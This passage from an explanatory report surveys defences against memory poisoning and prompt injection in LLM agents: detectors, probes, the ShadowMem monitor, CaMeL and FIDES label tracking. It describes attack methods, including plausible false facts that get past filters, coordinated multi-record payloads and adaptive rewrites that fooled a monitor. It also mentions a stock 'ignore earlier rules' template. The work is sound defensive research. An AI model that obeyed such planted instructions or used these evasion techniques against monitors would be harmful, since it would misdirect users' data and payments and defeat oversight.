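A search for the seven words would miss the planted text in Microsoft's own story about the finance chief. That text says that Relecloud, an invented company, is the best cloud provider to recommend to businesses, and it contains none of the seven words. A defender could add "best" and "recommend" to the list, but those words also appear in ordinary shopping questions.

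False alarms are just as easy to construct. Microsoft gives "cite sources when summarizing research" as an example of a normal rule a user might set. If a university library offered students a prompt link containing that rule, the search would flag the link because of the word "cite".

The queries also can't check the text of a shared conversation, because the link doesn't contain it. A match doesn't show that the assistant saved anything, and Microsoft doesn't report how many harmless links its queries flag.

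### Incoming content

Content filters check the text of a page, email or file for injected instructions. Dash and colleagues ran four existing prompt injection detectors on MPBench attacks and harmless examples, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning. They report detection rates for strong-signal attacks, such as explicit commands, and weak-signal attacks, such as plausible false facts, but not for each of the six attack classes.

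| Detector | All attacks caught | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
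| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than attacks. PromptArmor did best overall but still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. It also uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, which makes it expensive to run on everything an agent reads.

Weak-signal facts get past detectors because their wording may contain nothing wrong. The false network manual described earlier could differ from a genuine one only in the address it gives, and a detector that reads the sentence alone cannot tell whose address that is. Retraining can help only if poisoned facts differ detectably from true ones. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection of weak-signal attacks from 18% to 47%, but its false alarm rate rose sixteenfold.

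Pulipaka and colleagues report much better results for a document scanner. They inserted payloads into 900 documents and prompted five open-weight models to identify whether each document contained an injection and to quote where it began and ended, so that a program could cut out the payload and keep the rest. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, detected at least 99.9% of payloads and located at least 95.5% of them. The smallest model detected between 68% and 86%. None of the five flagged a harmless document.

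The studies' results differ mostly because the detectors had different things to find. The scanner had to find payloads built from 20 templates, such as a request to update the user's profile hidden in a page's code, or a standard instruction to ignore earlier rules. These are strong-signal attacks in MPBench's terms. The scanner result shows that a good model can find hidden commands, but not that it can recognise a false fact.

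### Memories that are harmful only in combination

Dash and colleagues argue that it is better to check a memory just before the agent saves it. A program could then compare the proposed memory with what the agent is allowed to store and which addresses it may contact. Such a check usually examines one memory at a time, and Gao and colleagues built their MemPoison benchmark partly to find out what it misses.

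In the main example, an attacker supplies three statements in separate conversations: a company has two environments for running its software, the new one responds faster, and the new one is at a given address. That address belongs to the attacker. An agent that later looks for the fastest environment can combine the three statements and send the software to the attacker.

The benchmark has 1,227 hand-checked cases of three kinds: a single harmful record, several records that do harm together, and a record that does harm only during a certain task. The researchers tested ten models and counted how often their answers matched the attacker's target.

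| Defence | Single harmful record | Harmful together | Harmful when triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual memories | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Combination of defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped about nine in ten of the single-record attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only a little over half of those that combined records. The filter for unusual memories hardly affected single-record attacks but more than halved the success of combined ones, perhaps because removing any one record can make the attack fail. Accuracy on harmless tasks stayed close to 94% with all of these defences. By contrast, a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability cut that accuracy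 to 61% and still left most attacks working.

Gao and colleagues also removed records after retrieval to see how each one contributed to the answer. Let Δ₁ be the change in the answer when they remove record 1, Δ₂ the change when they remove record 2, and Δ₁₂ the change when they remove both. The interaction between the records is

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

If the harmful answer needs both records, removing either one or both changes the answer completely. A complete change counts as 1, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the records act independently, their effects add up and Ω is 0. The average in the combination cases was 0.176, which indicates that the records worked together to some extent. Removing all the planted pieces made 89% of the corrupted answers clean again.

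The benchmark's examples are more suspicious than the description "harmless alone" suggests. The third statement about the company's software contains the attacker's address, so a check against a list of approved addresses could catch it without examining the other two. The example of a triggered record tells the agent to copy monthly financial reports to an outside address, which many reviewers would question immediately. Write-time checks might perform worse against better-disguised records than these figures show.

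### Comparing saved memories with each other

A defence can also compare memories when the agent retrieves several, looking for one that does not fit with the others. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, more defences operate at this stage than at any other. The best-known is *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025). One example in the paper is a memory with the instruction to prioritise emails that look urgent, which is reasonable advice unless the email is from a fraudster.

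A-MemGuard works in four steps:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the user's request.
2. For each memory separately, the model explains how it would apply to the request. The system reduces each explanation to a chain of connected things and actions.
3. A scoring function measures how far each chain departs from the others, and the system drops any memory whose score exceeds a set threshold.
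4. The system saves the rejected chain as a "lesson". Before the agent acts, it compares the plan with past lessons and revises the plan if they are similar.

Wei and colleagues tested this defence on agents that answer factual questions or query medical records, and on a group of agents working together. On the medical agent, it cut the success rate of direct attacks by more than 97%. They report a cut of more than 60% for indirect attacks, in which the attacker gets the agent to save its own errors as precedents. The abstract's claim of a reduction of over 95% is too optimistic for attacks by outsiders who can only supply text, because these are closer to the indirect attacks.

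The method assumes that most of the memories are benign. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack called FARMA that breaks this assumption by adding enough consistent false entries to form a majority. An attacker may not need to add that many entries directly. In the MemoryDojo experiments, payloads often produced copies of themselves as the agent worked, and these copies would support each other in a vote.

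A vote also needs several relevant memories. The adapted version of A-MemGuard in the *MemForm* (2026) benchmark skips the comparison when there is only one record. This is a serious limitation for personal assistants, because a user's memory may contain only one entry about where to upload exported files. If an attacker wrote that entry, no other entry will contradict it.

In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das examine the metadata of entries as well as their content. Their detector searches for signs of coordination, which could expose an attacker who controls several accounts and writes a batch of entries, but it seems less likely to help when one document plants one memory. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that an agent's summary of a poisoned page is the agent's own work and may look like any other summary. Distinguishing it requires a record of its origin.

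### Signals inside the model

A model's operator can observe its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in those numbers. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes to distinguish documents with a memory-poisoning payload from ordinary ones.

The results are reported as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the alert threshold changes. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

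The best probes for each of six models reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99, and as few as 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95. The signal was clearest in the middle and later layers, which suggests that the probes respond to how the model processes the request to save something, not just to particular words.

A probe trained on one model did not work on another without adjustment. When the researchers compressed both models' activations into a shared set of dimensions, AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.54. When they instead rotated one model's activations to line up with the other's, it rose to between 0.74 and 0.85. Probes trained directly on the second model scored only 0.77 to 0.88 in the same test, so most of the shortfall from 0.99 comes from the test's setup, not the transfer. Different models therefore seem to share some of the pattern, but a defender has to work out the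 alignment for each pair of models.

A detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false alarm rates that a real product needs. For example, if the scores of poisoned and harmless documents follow two bell curves of equal width and the threshold allows a 1% false alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 catches about 41% of attacks, and one with an AUROC of 0.99 catches about 83%.

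The researchers also measured attention, which determines how much each part of the text contributes to the model's processing of other parts. Successful payloads received more attention than failed ones in every vulnerable model. However, payloads also received noticeable attention in GPT-OSS-20B, which saved none of them in a limited test, so attention alone would be a poor way to detect poisoned content.

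### Watching what the agent does

An attack that gets past every earlier check may still show in the agent's actions. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ShadowMem, a monitor that keeps its own security notes while an agent works. Before each action, ShadowMem updates the notes with what has just happened, then a judge reads them and approves or blocks the action. Both steps run on one small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on labelled examples of safe and harmful actions. Reading short notes takes much less computation than rereading the full history before every action.

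In one case, a user asked an agent to find a strategy document, then look up an outside contact, then email the document to that person. Each request was ordinary office work. ShadowMem recorded that the document was confidential and that the contact worked for a possible competitor. It allowed the first two steps and blocked the email.

Chains of requests like this one succeeded every time against an undefended GPT-5.1 agent and 8.3% of the time against one using ShadowMem. The defended agent still completed 17 of the 18 harmless test tasks (94.4%). These percentages rest on few cases because the researchers used 276 of their 335 tasks for training.

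ShadowMem also did well against instructions hidden in tool results. In tests on banking and Slack tasks with three models, the strongest attack succeeded in 93% to 98% of cases without a defence and in none with ShadowMem. Its training included all five kinds of attack in the tests, so it may not do as well against a new kind.

An untrained version of ShadowMem also blocked every chain attack, but it blocked every harmless task too. Reporting only its attack success rate of zero would therefore be misleading.

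None of these experiments tested memory poisoning, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues say is out of scope. ShadowMem starts each task with empty notes. If a web page planted a false upload address in the agent's memory last month, the monitor would see the address only when the agent retrieved it, possibly labelled as the user's own preference. The monitor might still block an upload to an unknown server, but it would have no evidence from when the address was planted.

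### Why most alerts could be false

Harmless memories vastly outnumber poisoned ones in ordinary use, so most alerts can be false alarms even when a detector is accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 write in 10,000 is poisoned (nobody has measured the real rate), and that a detector catches 95% of poisoned writes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Only about 1 in 100 of its alerts would then be for a poisoned write.

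Among a million writes, 100 are poisoned and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 harmless memories. The share of alerts that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

Fewer than 1 alert in 100 is therefore real. For half of the alerts to be real at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. PromptArmor's rate of 1% in the MPBench test, the second lowest of the four original detectors, is about a hundred times too high. The document scanner raised no false alarms on 900 harmless documents, but this doesn't show that it meets the target, because its true rate could still be about 1 in 300.

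A second check can help. If another detector with the same rates were run only on the flagged memories, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 90 poisoned and 100 harmless memories would still be flagged. Real detectors are unlikely to be that independent, since both could easily misclassify an unusual but harmless sentence.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. Quietly declining to save a harmless memory affects the user little, but stopping an agent in the middle of a job is more disruptive. Longer tasks are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. A detector that wrongly blocks 1% of steps would interrupt about 18% of 20-step tasks. In the tests of ShadowMem, a standard injection detector reduced the share of harmless tasks that a GPT-4o-mini agent completed from 62% to 24%.

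### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these scores come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows the defence can try different wordings until one gets past it, so tests that let the attacker adapt are more informative.

Pulipaka and colleagues did this with defences that rely on the assistant to notice and refuse planted text. One was a warning in the system prompt, which a separate language model had repeatedly revised after studying failures. Its main rule was to save a memory only if the user's own typed message requested it. Another defence combined a simpler warning with markers around each document that labelled its content as untrusted. The researchers then searched for a payload again, this time with access to the defended prompt format. The table shows how often models using their own memory tool saved planted behaviour memories.

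| Model | No defence | Optimised warning: original attack | Optimised warning: adapted attack | Warning and markers: original attack | Warning and markers: adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
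| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

(The paper's text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2% for DeepSeek.) The optimised warning was a nearly complete defence against the original attack for all six models, but not against the adapted attack for Kimi K2.6, even though the researchers had used an earlier Kimi model to develop the warning. The simple warning alone reduced Gemini's rate to zero but left GPT-5.4's at 96.8%.

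A developer who chose the better of the two defences for each model could keep the rate below 4% for every model except DeepSeek. That is encouraging, but the developer would have to see the results before choosing. The adapted attack was sometimes weaker than the original, as it was against DeepSeek with the markers, so it was not the best possible attack. A real attacker might do better than both.

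The warnings did little harm to ordinary use. In 840 tests where a user directly asked the assistant to remember something, it saved a memory in all but one. These tests contained no documents, so they didn't measure whether the assistant would still remember a fact from a file when asked. Another drawback is that the optimised warning includes an instruction not to mention the injection, so the user never learns that the document was hostile. The warning also offers little protection against prompt links, which arrive as the user's own message.

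ShadowMem held up better against attackers who knew how it worked. Chain attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time when they included instructions aimed at both its notes and its judge, up from 8.3%. The success rate rose to 25% when the researchers let a coding agent running on GPT-5.5 read the notes and the judge's reasons after each failure and rewrite the attack.

In one of those successful attacks, the attacker wanted the agent to delete a confidential document that two colleagues shared. The rewritten request explained in advance why the file was still marked confidential and why the colleagues no longer needed it. ShadowMem recorded the warning signs in its notes but accepted the explanations, because nothing in the agent's work contradicted them. A plausible false fact gets past a content filter for much the same reason.

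These results suggest that some of the reported scores are more reliable than others. MPBench's low detection rates for weak-signal attacks are fairly reliable evidence of weakness, since the detectors failed before anyone tried to evade them. The best evidence of protection is for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with the stronger warnings, which still worked against an adapted attack, though the test covered only planted documents. For ShadowMem, 25% is a more cautious estimate than 8.3%, and it applies to chains of harmful requests. The document scanner and the probes earned their near-perfect scores on payloads that were not designed to evade them, so developers should treat those scores as upper limits until someone tests them against payloads that are.

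## Isolating content and tracking its origin

Detectors miss many false facts because the wording doesn't show that they are false. Isolation limits what outside text can reach, and provenance tracking records where it came from, so neither method relies on wording.

### Keeping links, chats and stores apart

An assistant can put the prompt from a link in the message box and wait for the user to send it, which takes one key press. This would have stopped the automatic sending that Tenable found in ChatGPT and the one-click attacks on Copilot and Comet. But it does not protect people who press Enter without reading, and the companies behind promotional "Summarize with AI" buttons rely on people doing that. A stricter assistant could treat the link's text as outside content and ask before using it to save a memory or open a mailbox. Useful links that search the user's own email would then need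 an extra confirmation.

An application could open a shared conversation without giving it access to the recipient's memory or connected accounts. In Check Point's demonstration, this would have kept the planted instruction from reading the victim's Gmail, although the instruction could still have passed on whatever the victim typed. The drawback is that someone who continues a colleague's travel plan could not check it against their own calendar until they connected the calendar to that chat. This safeguard would not have stopped Goyal's attack, which ran code in the ChatGPT website itself. The demonstrations did not test these two safeguards, so the case for them rests on how the attacks worked.

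Separate stores for each user would stop MINJA, which works only if a victim's session retrieves records that the attacker's session left. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes experiments with simulated users in which one user's entries leaked to another through a shared store. Splitting the store, filtering entries by owner and checking the owner of each retrieved entry all blocked the leak. However, isolating users' entries also prevents an agent from learning from other users' examples.

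Separate stores for each kind of task would help less. In the MemoryDojo tests, attacks on Letta mainly affected tasks in the payload's own domain, and separate stores would not have prevented that. Users would also have to repeat themselves, for example by mentioning an allergy both when planning a trip and when ordering lunch. Neither kind of separation protects users from what their own agent saves, as with Unit 42's travel chatbot, which already had a separate memory for each user.

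Operators also need to keep instances from writing to a shared service. Giving agents read-only access to OpenAI's package service would have closed Check Point's channel, but agents could no longer leave a finished file there for another agent to reuse. OpenAI's agents also used a public wiki, outside its internal services, in the same way. To prevent that, an operator would have to stop agents from submitting text to websites, which would also stop them from filling in ordinary forms.

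### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

These barriers do not help when the task itself requires outside text, as answering an email does. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets an agent use such text without letting the text control what the agent does.

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL builds on a design he proposed in 2023. In that design, a privileged model plans the work and calls tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads outside text. The privileged model never sees that text and refers to the quarantined model's results by name, much as a spreadsheet formula refers to a cell.

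The DeepMind researchers found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An instruction planted in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The plan would run as written and send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes this gap by tracking where each value came from. Willison gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

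1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that gets the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may read it. Because the address came from the email, it inherits the email's tags.
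5. Before the interpreter sends the reminder, a rule checks the tags. It allows the message if the recipient is already trusted. If not, CaMeL can ask the user.

In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe the rules as short functions that receive the proposed action, its inputs and their tags, and return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Their own system also checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can reject a bad plan at the start instead of partway through.

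### What CaMeL guarantees and what it costs

A planted instruction cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never received it. It can change the values the program handles, but the rules limit where those values can go. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, points out that untrusted data can also determine which branch already in the plan runs. If the plan is to phone an engineer when an email reports an emergency, a false email can trigger the call but not a bank transfer.

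The guarantee depends on the request coming from the user. A prompt link breaks this condition because the attacker writes the request that the privileged model uses to make its plan. Saved memories create the same problem if an application adds them to the privileged model's prompt as trusted text.

CaMeL also has gaps in how it protects secrets. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that changes the variable never runs, so CaMeL does not mark the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the customer is rich. The paper also describes how CaMeL's retry loop can leak a secret one bit at a time.

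The main drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own system, completed 59, but a small share of attacks succeeded against it. A competitor's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best, but Garby and colleagues also found that switching on the rules halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Much of the drop therefore seems to come from the rules rather than from using two models.

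Planning in advance is also harder when the agent controls a whole computer, because the planner has to prepare for screens it has not seen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the plans for such tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Each extra branch is another choice that untrusted content might influence.

A false fact can still mislead the agent within an allowed plan. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a quarantined model that is asked whether a software issue is marked critical and wrongly answers "true". The plan continues because the answer has the right form. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), CaMeL's developers explicitly did not try to prevent attacks whose only effect is misleading text. If a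 user asks how to stay connected to the office network, CaMeL could work as designed and still repeat the attacker's address from the false manual described earlier.

### Labels that follow the data

FIDES, a Microsoft system from 2025, relies on information-flow control, a long-established security method in which software labels data and carries the labels through each step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two labels for integrity, T for trusted and U for untrusted. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the "join" of their labels, written ⊔:

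T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U and U ⊔ U = U.

A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted. Confidentiality labels follow a similar rule. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

FIDES also labels the context window. Its strictest rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if

ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = T,

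where ℓ(call) is the label of the context in which the model chose the action, and ℓ(a₁) to ℓ(aₙ) are the labels of its inputs, such as the amount and the account number. A developer can relax this for some inputs, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but not trusted text.

If the planner read every email, its context would soon be untrusted and the rule would block most useful actions. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in named variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading. The planner can also ask an isolated model a narrow question, such as whether any email requests a meeting. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a developer may decide that the planner can safely read it. The planner can open a variable in full, but its context then becomes untrusted and the agent can do less.

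Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. No planted instruction succeeded with the rules on, after they excluded cases the benchmark had misjudged. With the rules off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against a standard agent. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without attacks.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
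| Standard agent, rules off | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Standard agent, rules on | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, rules on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data in variables recovered some of the lost task completions in three of the four areas. In travel, it reduced completions further, because the rules already allowed most travel tools in an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Both models are now old, so current ones may lose fewer completions.

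Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons are unfair to FIDES. Many real agents ask the user before any consequential action, whereas FIDES needs to ask only when it cannot show that an action follows the rules. Prudentia, their improved version, gives the planner the rules in advance and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of data once, so a user can approve an email containing a ten-item to-do list instead of ten separate actions. However, that approval also covers any harmful item on the list.

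### A false account number, one week later

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's web page. An attacker has added a sentence to the page saying that the supplier's bank account now ends in 4417. The assistant saves the summary. A week later, the user asks it to pay the supplier £600.

| Step | If the label survives | If compaction drops the label |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant reads the page | The account number is U | The account number is U |
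| A model summarises the page at the user's request | T ⊔ U = U | T ⊔ U = U |
| Compaction saves a shorter version to memory | The entry is U and lists the page as its source | The entry has no label, so the store treats it as the agent's own work and marks it T |
| The assistant retrieves the entry a week later | U | T |
| The assistant proposes a payment, with the supplier and amount from the user and the account number from memory | T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U | T ⊔ T ⊔ T = T |
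| The rule checks the payment | It blocks the payment, and the assistant asks the user to verify the account | It allows the payment to the attacker |

The same rule runs in both cases, and the saved sentence may be identical. Only the label differs, so the application has to store the label in a separate field that the text cannot change. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) compares its own design with several simpler filters. One of them lets risky text through if the memory contains a phrase such as "user-confirmed", which an attacker could include in the payload.

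### Tests of labels that last

FIDES lost a label in this way in a test case from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026). An agent saved a financial forecast in one session and put it in a report in another. FIDES kept labels only within a session, so it could not connect the report to the forecast's source. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, made the connection because it saved a record of the data's origins with the memory.

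A label can also change when a trusted tool passes on untrusted text. In simulations for *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), every attack succeeded when the memory system gave such text the tool's high level of trust, and none succeeded when the text kept the label of its original source. The paper does not implement the tracking needed to keep that label, which it describes as the hard part.

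*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) explains that tracking where content came from is hard because models paraphrase and combine what they read. Labeling everything derived from an untrusted source as untrusted is the safest approach, but it could block much of an agent's useful work. After a few months, most of an assistant's summaries may contain something from a web page or an email.

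*MemLineage* is designed to be more selective. It estimates how strongly each old entry influenced a new one, and marks the new entry as untrusted only if the influence of an untrusted entry is above a threshold. It then blocks sensitive actions based on untrusted entries but still lets the assistant use them to answer ordinary questions. In a simulated test, it stopped all three kinds of attack, whereas a defence that only verified who had written each entry stopped one. In six banking tests with a deliberately vulnerable agent, the number of successful attacks fell from six to none.

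The threshold is a weak point because influence can fade with each rewrite. In one test, the weight of the K-th link in a chain of summaries was

w(K) = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

The first link has a weight of 0.9 and the fifth about 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 keeps the label after one summary but loses it at the fifth, so the paper recommends 0.10 for chains of that length. A lower threshold also marks more harmless entries as untrusted. The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the defence, but a real attacker might try to get a payload summarised many times.

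*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes a simpler rule that does not estimate influence. Each memory entry gets a permanent label, and a session that retrieves a tainted entry can no longer use tools that send data out. This prevents a planted memory from causing a leak through those tools if the developer has listed them all. But retrieving a single tainted note about a restaurant would also stop the user from sending an email in that session.

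### Source-aware retrieval and compaction

Dash and colleagues propose that an agent take a text's source into account when retrieving or summarising it, but they did not test either idea. They suggest that retrieval could rank entries from untrusted sources lower or quarantine them. Suppose a planted memory matches the user's question with a score of 0.82 and the user's own note scores 0.78. Subtracting 0.10 from the scores of entries from outside sources puts the user's note first. The same penalty could lower the rank of a hotel's real check-in time, which the assistant knows only from an email.

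In an experiment described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, stronger penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy lost to plain false statements, but they could also exclude genuine evidence.

*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) instead gives a trust score to each agent that writes to memory. In a test where a reliable agent began to write contradictory entries, its score fell by 72%. Such a score can limit a long attack, but it adjusts too late to catch the first bad entry, which may be enough for the attack to succeed.

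A compaction filter could exclude external text from the summary or summarise it separately. Separate summaries work better with labels. If a model combines the user's nut allergy with details from a restaurant's website, the whole summary becomes untrusted, but with two summaries the allergy can remain trusted. In Unit 42's attack, a separate summary of the web page could still have included the attacker's instructions, but they would have been labelled as coming from the page. Summarising separately requires another model call and may lose connections between what the user said and what the page said.

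### Asking the user and holding back conflicts

In *PerMIT* (2026), an untrusted memory can become trusted only if the application displays its exact text and the user accepts it. The application then creates a new, confirmed entry and leaves the original untrusted. Displaying the text would have exposed the false details that Gemini saved after an unrelated "yes". Each confirmation also covers only one value for one tool, so accepting an account number for a payment does not approve the rest of the page. A machine-checked proof covers the core design for a single user, but no proof can ensure that the user recognises a false account number.

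Willison warns that people who constantly have to approve actions may start to approve everything. It therefore seems better to ask for approval when an untrusted memory is about to affect a payment than every time the assistant saves a note.

Forcepoint, a security company, proposes asking users only about risky memories. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan describes a program that stores each memory with its source, a risk score and a record of whether the user has confirmed it. The score rises by 30 points for wording such as "from now on", 30 for an unfamiliar contact or web domain, 40 for a contradiction with an existing memory and 20 for a sensitive subject such as banking. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the program holds the new one until the user decides. Faizan also suggests checking memories again at retrieval.

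The proposal comes with sample code, which Faizan calls a proof of concept, but no measurements. The code uses a simpler score. It adds 25 points for each of four word patterns it finds in a memory, plus 25 if the user has not confirmed the memory, and rejects anything that scores 50 or more. An unconfirmed note that a hotel booking is for two nights scores 50 because it contains the word "booking", so the code rejects it. An unconfirmed false note that the user has type 2 diabetes scores only 25 and passes.

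Checking for contradictions also favours the earliest entry. If that entry contains the attacker's account number, the program would later hold back the real one. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* adds that scoring makes poisoning harder but does not change how much an agent trusts the entries that pass.

### Removing everything derived from a bad source

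Deleting one bad entry may not be enough, because payloads in MemoryDojo often left copies in later entries. A study cited in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* found a similar problem with agents that learn new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance, while removing every skill derived from them restored more, but not all of it.

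A record of what each memory came from makes this kind of removal possible, but the removal can also delete a lot of good material, especially when each memory summarises a long stretch of conversation. The survey describes LinEra, a system that records everything the model could see when it wrote a memory. If the user deletes a source, LinEra makes every memory derived from it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. The question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries.

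An operator can also restore an older copy of the whole memory. This does not require a record of sources, but it loses every good memory saved since then, and it may bring back something the user has deliberately deleted. The survey therefore proposes that a rollback at time t to an earlier time t₀ should satisfy

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀)).

Here M is the memory, L is the part of it that the agent can use, and Pₜ applies the deletions and access rules in force at time t. The restored memory should match the old one except for anything the user has since deleted or the agent may no longer access. A rollback cannot undo actions outside the memory, such as sending an email or making a payment.

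*MemSecBench* (2026) tests whether a system can selectively repair a poisoned memory. It starts the attack test and the repair test from the same poisoned memory, so that neither test affects the other.

The survey, first published in April 2026 and revised in November, combines these ideas into five requirements for a memory system:

- The system verifies the source of each entry and checks that the source may write it.
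- An auditor can trace each entry back to its origin, including through summaries.
- A search returns only entries that the person asking may see.
- The operator can restore an earlier state without undoing later deletions.
- After a deletion, tests can recover the deleted information no more often than a limit set in advance.

These are criteria for judging a system, and the survey does not test one that meets all five. Its lead author works at MemTensor, whose researchers also develop memory software.

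### Whether distrusting outside sources makes memory useless

An assistant can label memories from emails, documents and web pages as untrusted and still use them. This matters because much of what makes its memory useful comes from these sources. For example, it can recommend a restaurant from a saved review, or report the account number given on a supplier's website without making a payment on that basis.

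*Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a memory store that records what other people say as their claims, not as facts. The store had no extra security rules, yet the agent never asserted a planted claim as true in 42 trials. This result is encouraging, but the trials used only 14 different test questions, so it does not rule out a failure rate of nearly 20%.

The objection is stronger when outside information has to determine what the agent does. An agent that pays invoices, for example, has to act on documents that other people wrote. Costa and colleagues found that in about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on data the agent had to read, compared with only 5% of its office tasks. How much distrust of outside data limits an agent therefore varies a lot with the kind of work. Distrust can also affect accuracy, because a rule that limits the influence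 of untrusted sources blocks their genuine corrections as well as their false claims.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* proposes a direct test of whether a protected memory is still useful:

U ≥ u_min > U₀.

U is the agent's score on tasks that need memory, with the protections on. U₀ is its score with memory switched off, and u_min is a minimum score the testers choose in advance. A system that blocks every attack by refusing to remember anything would fail this test.
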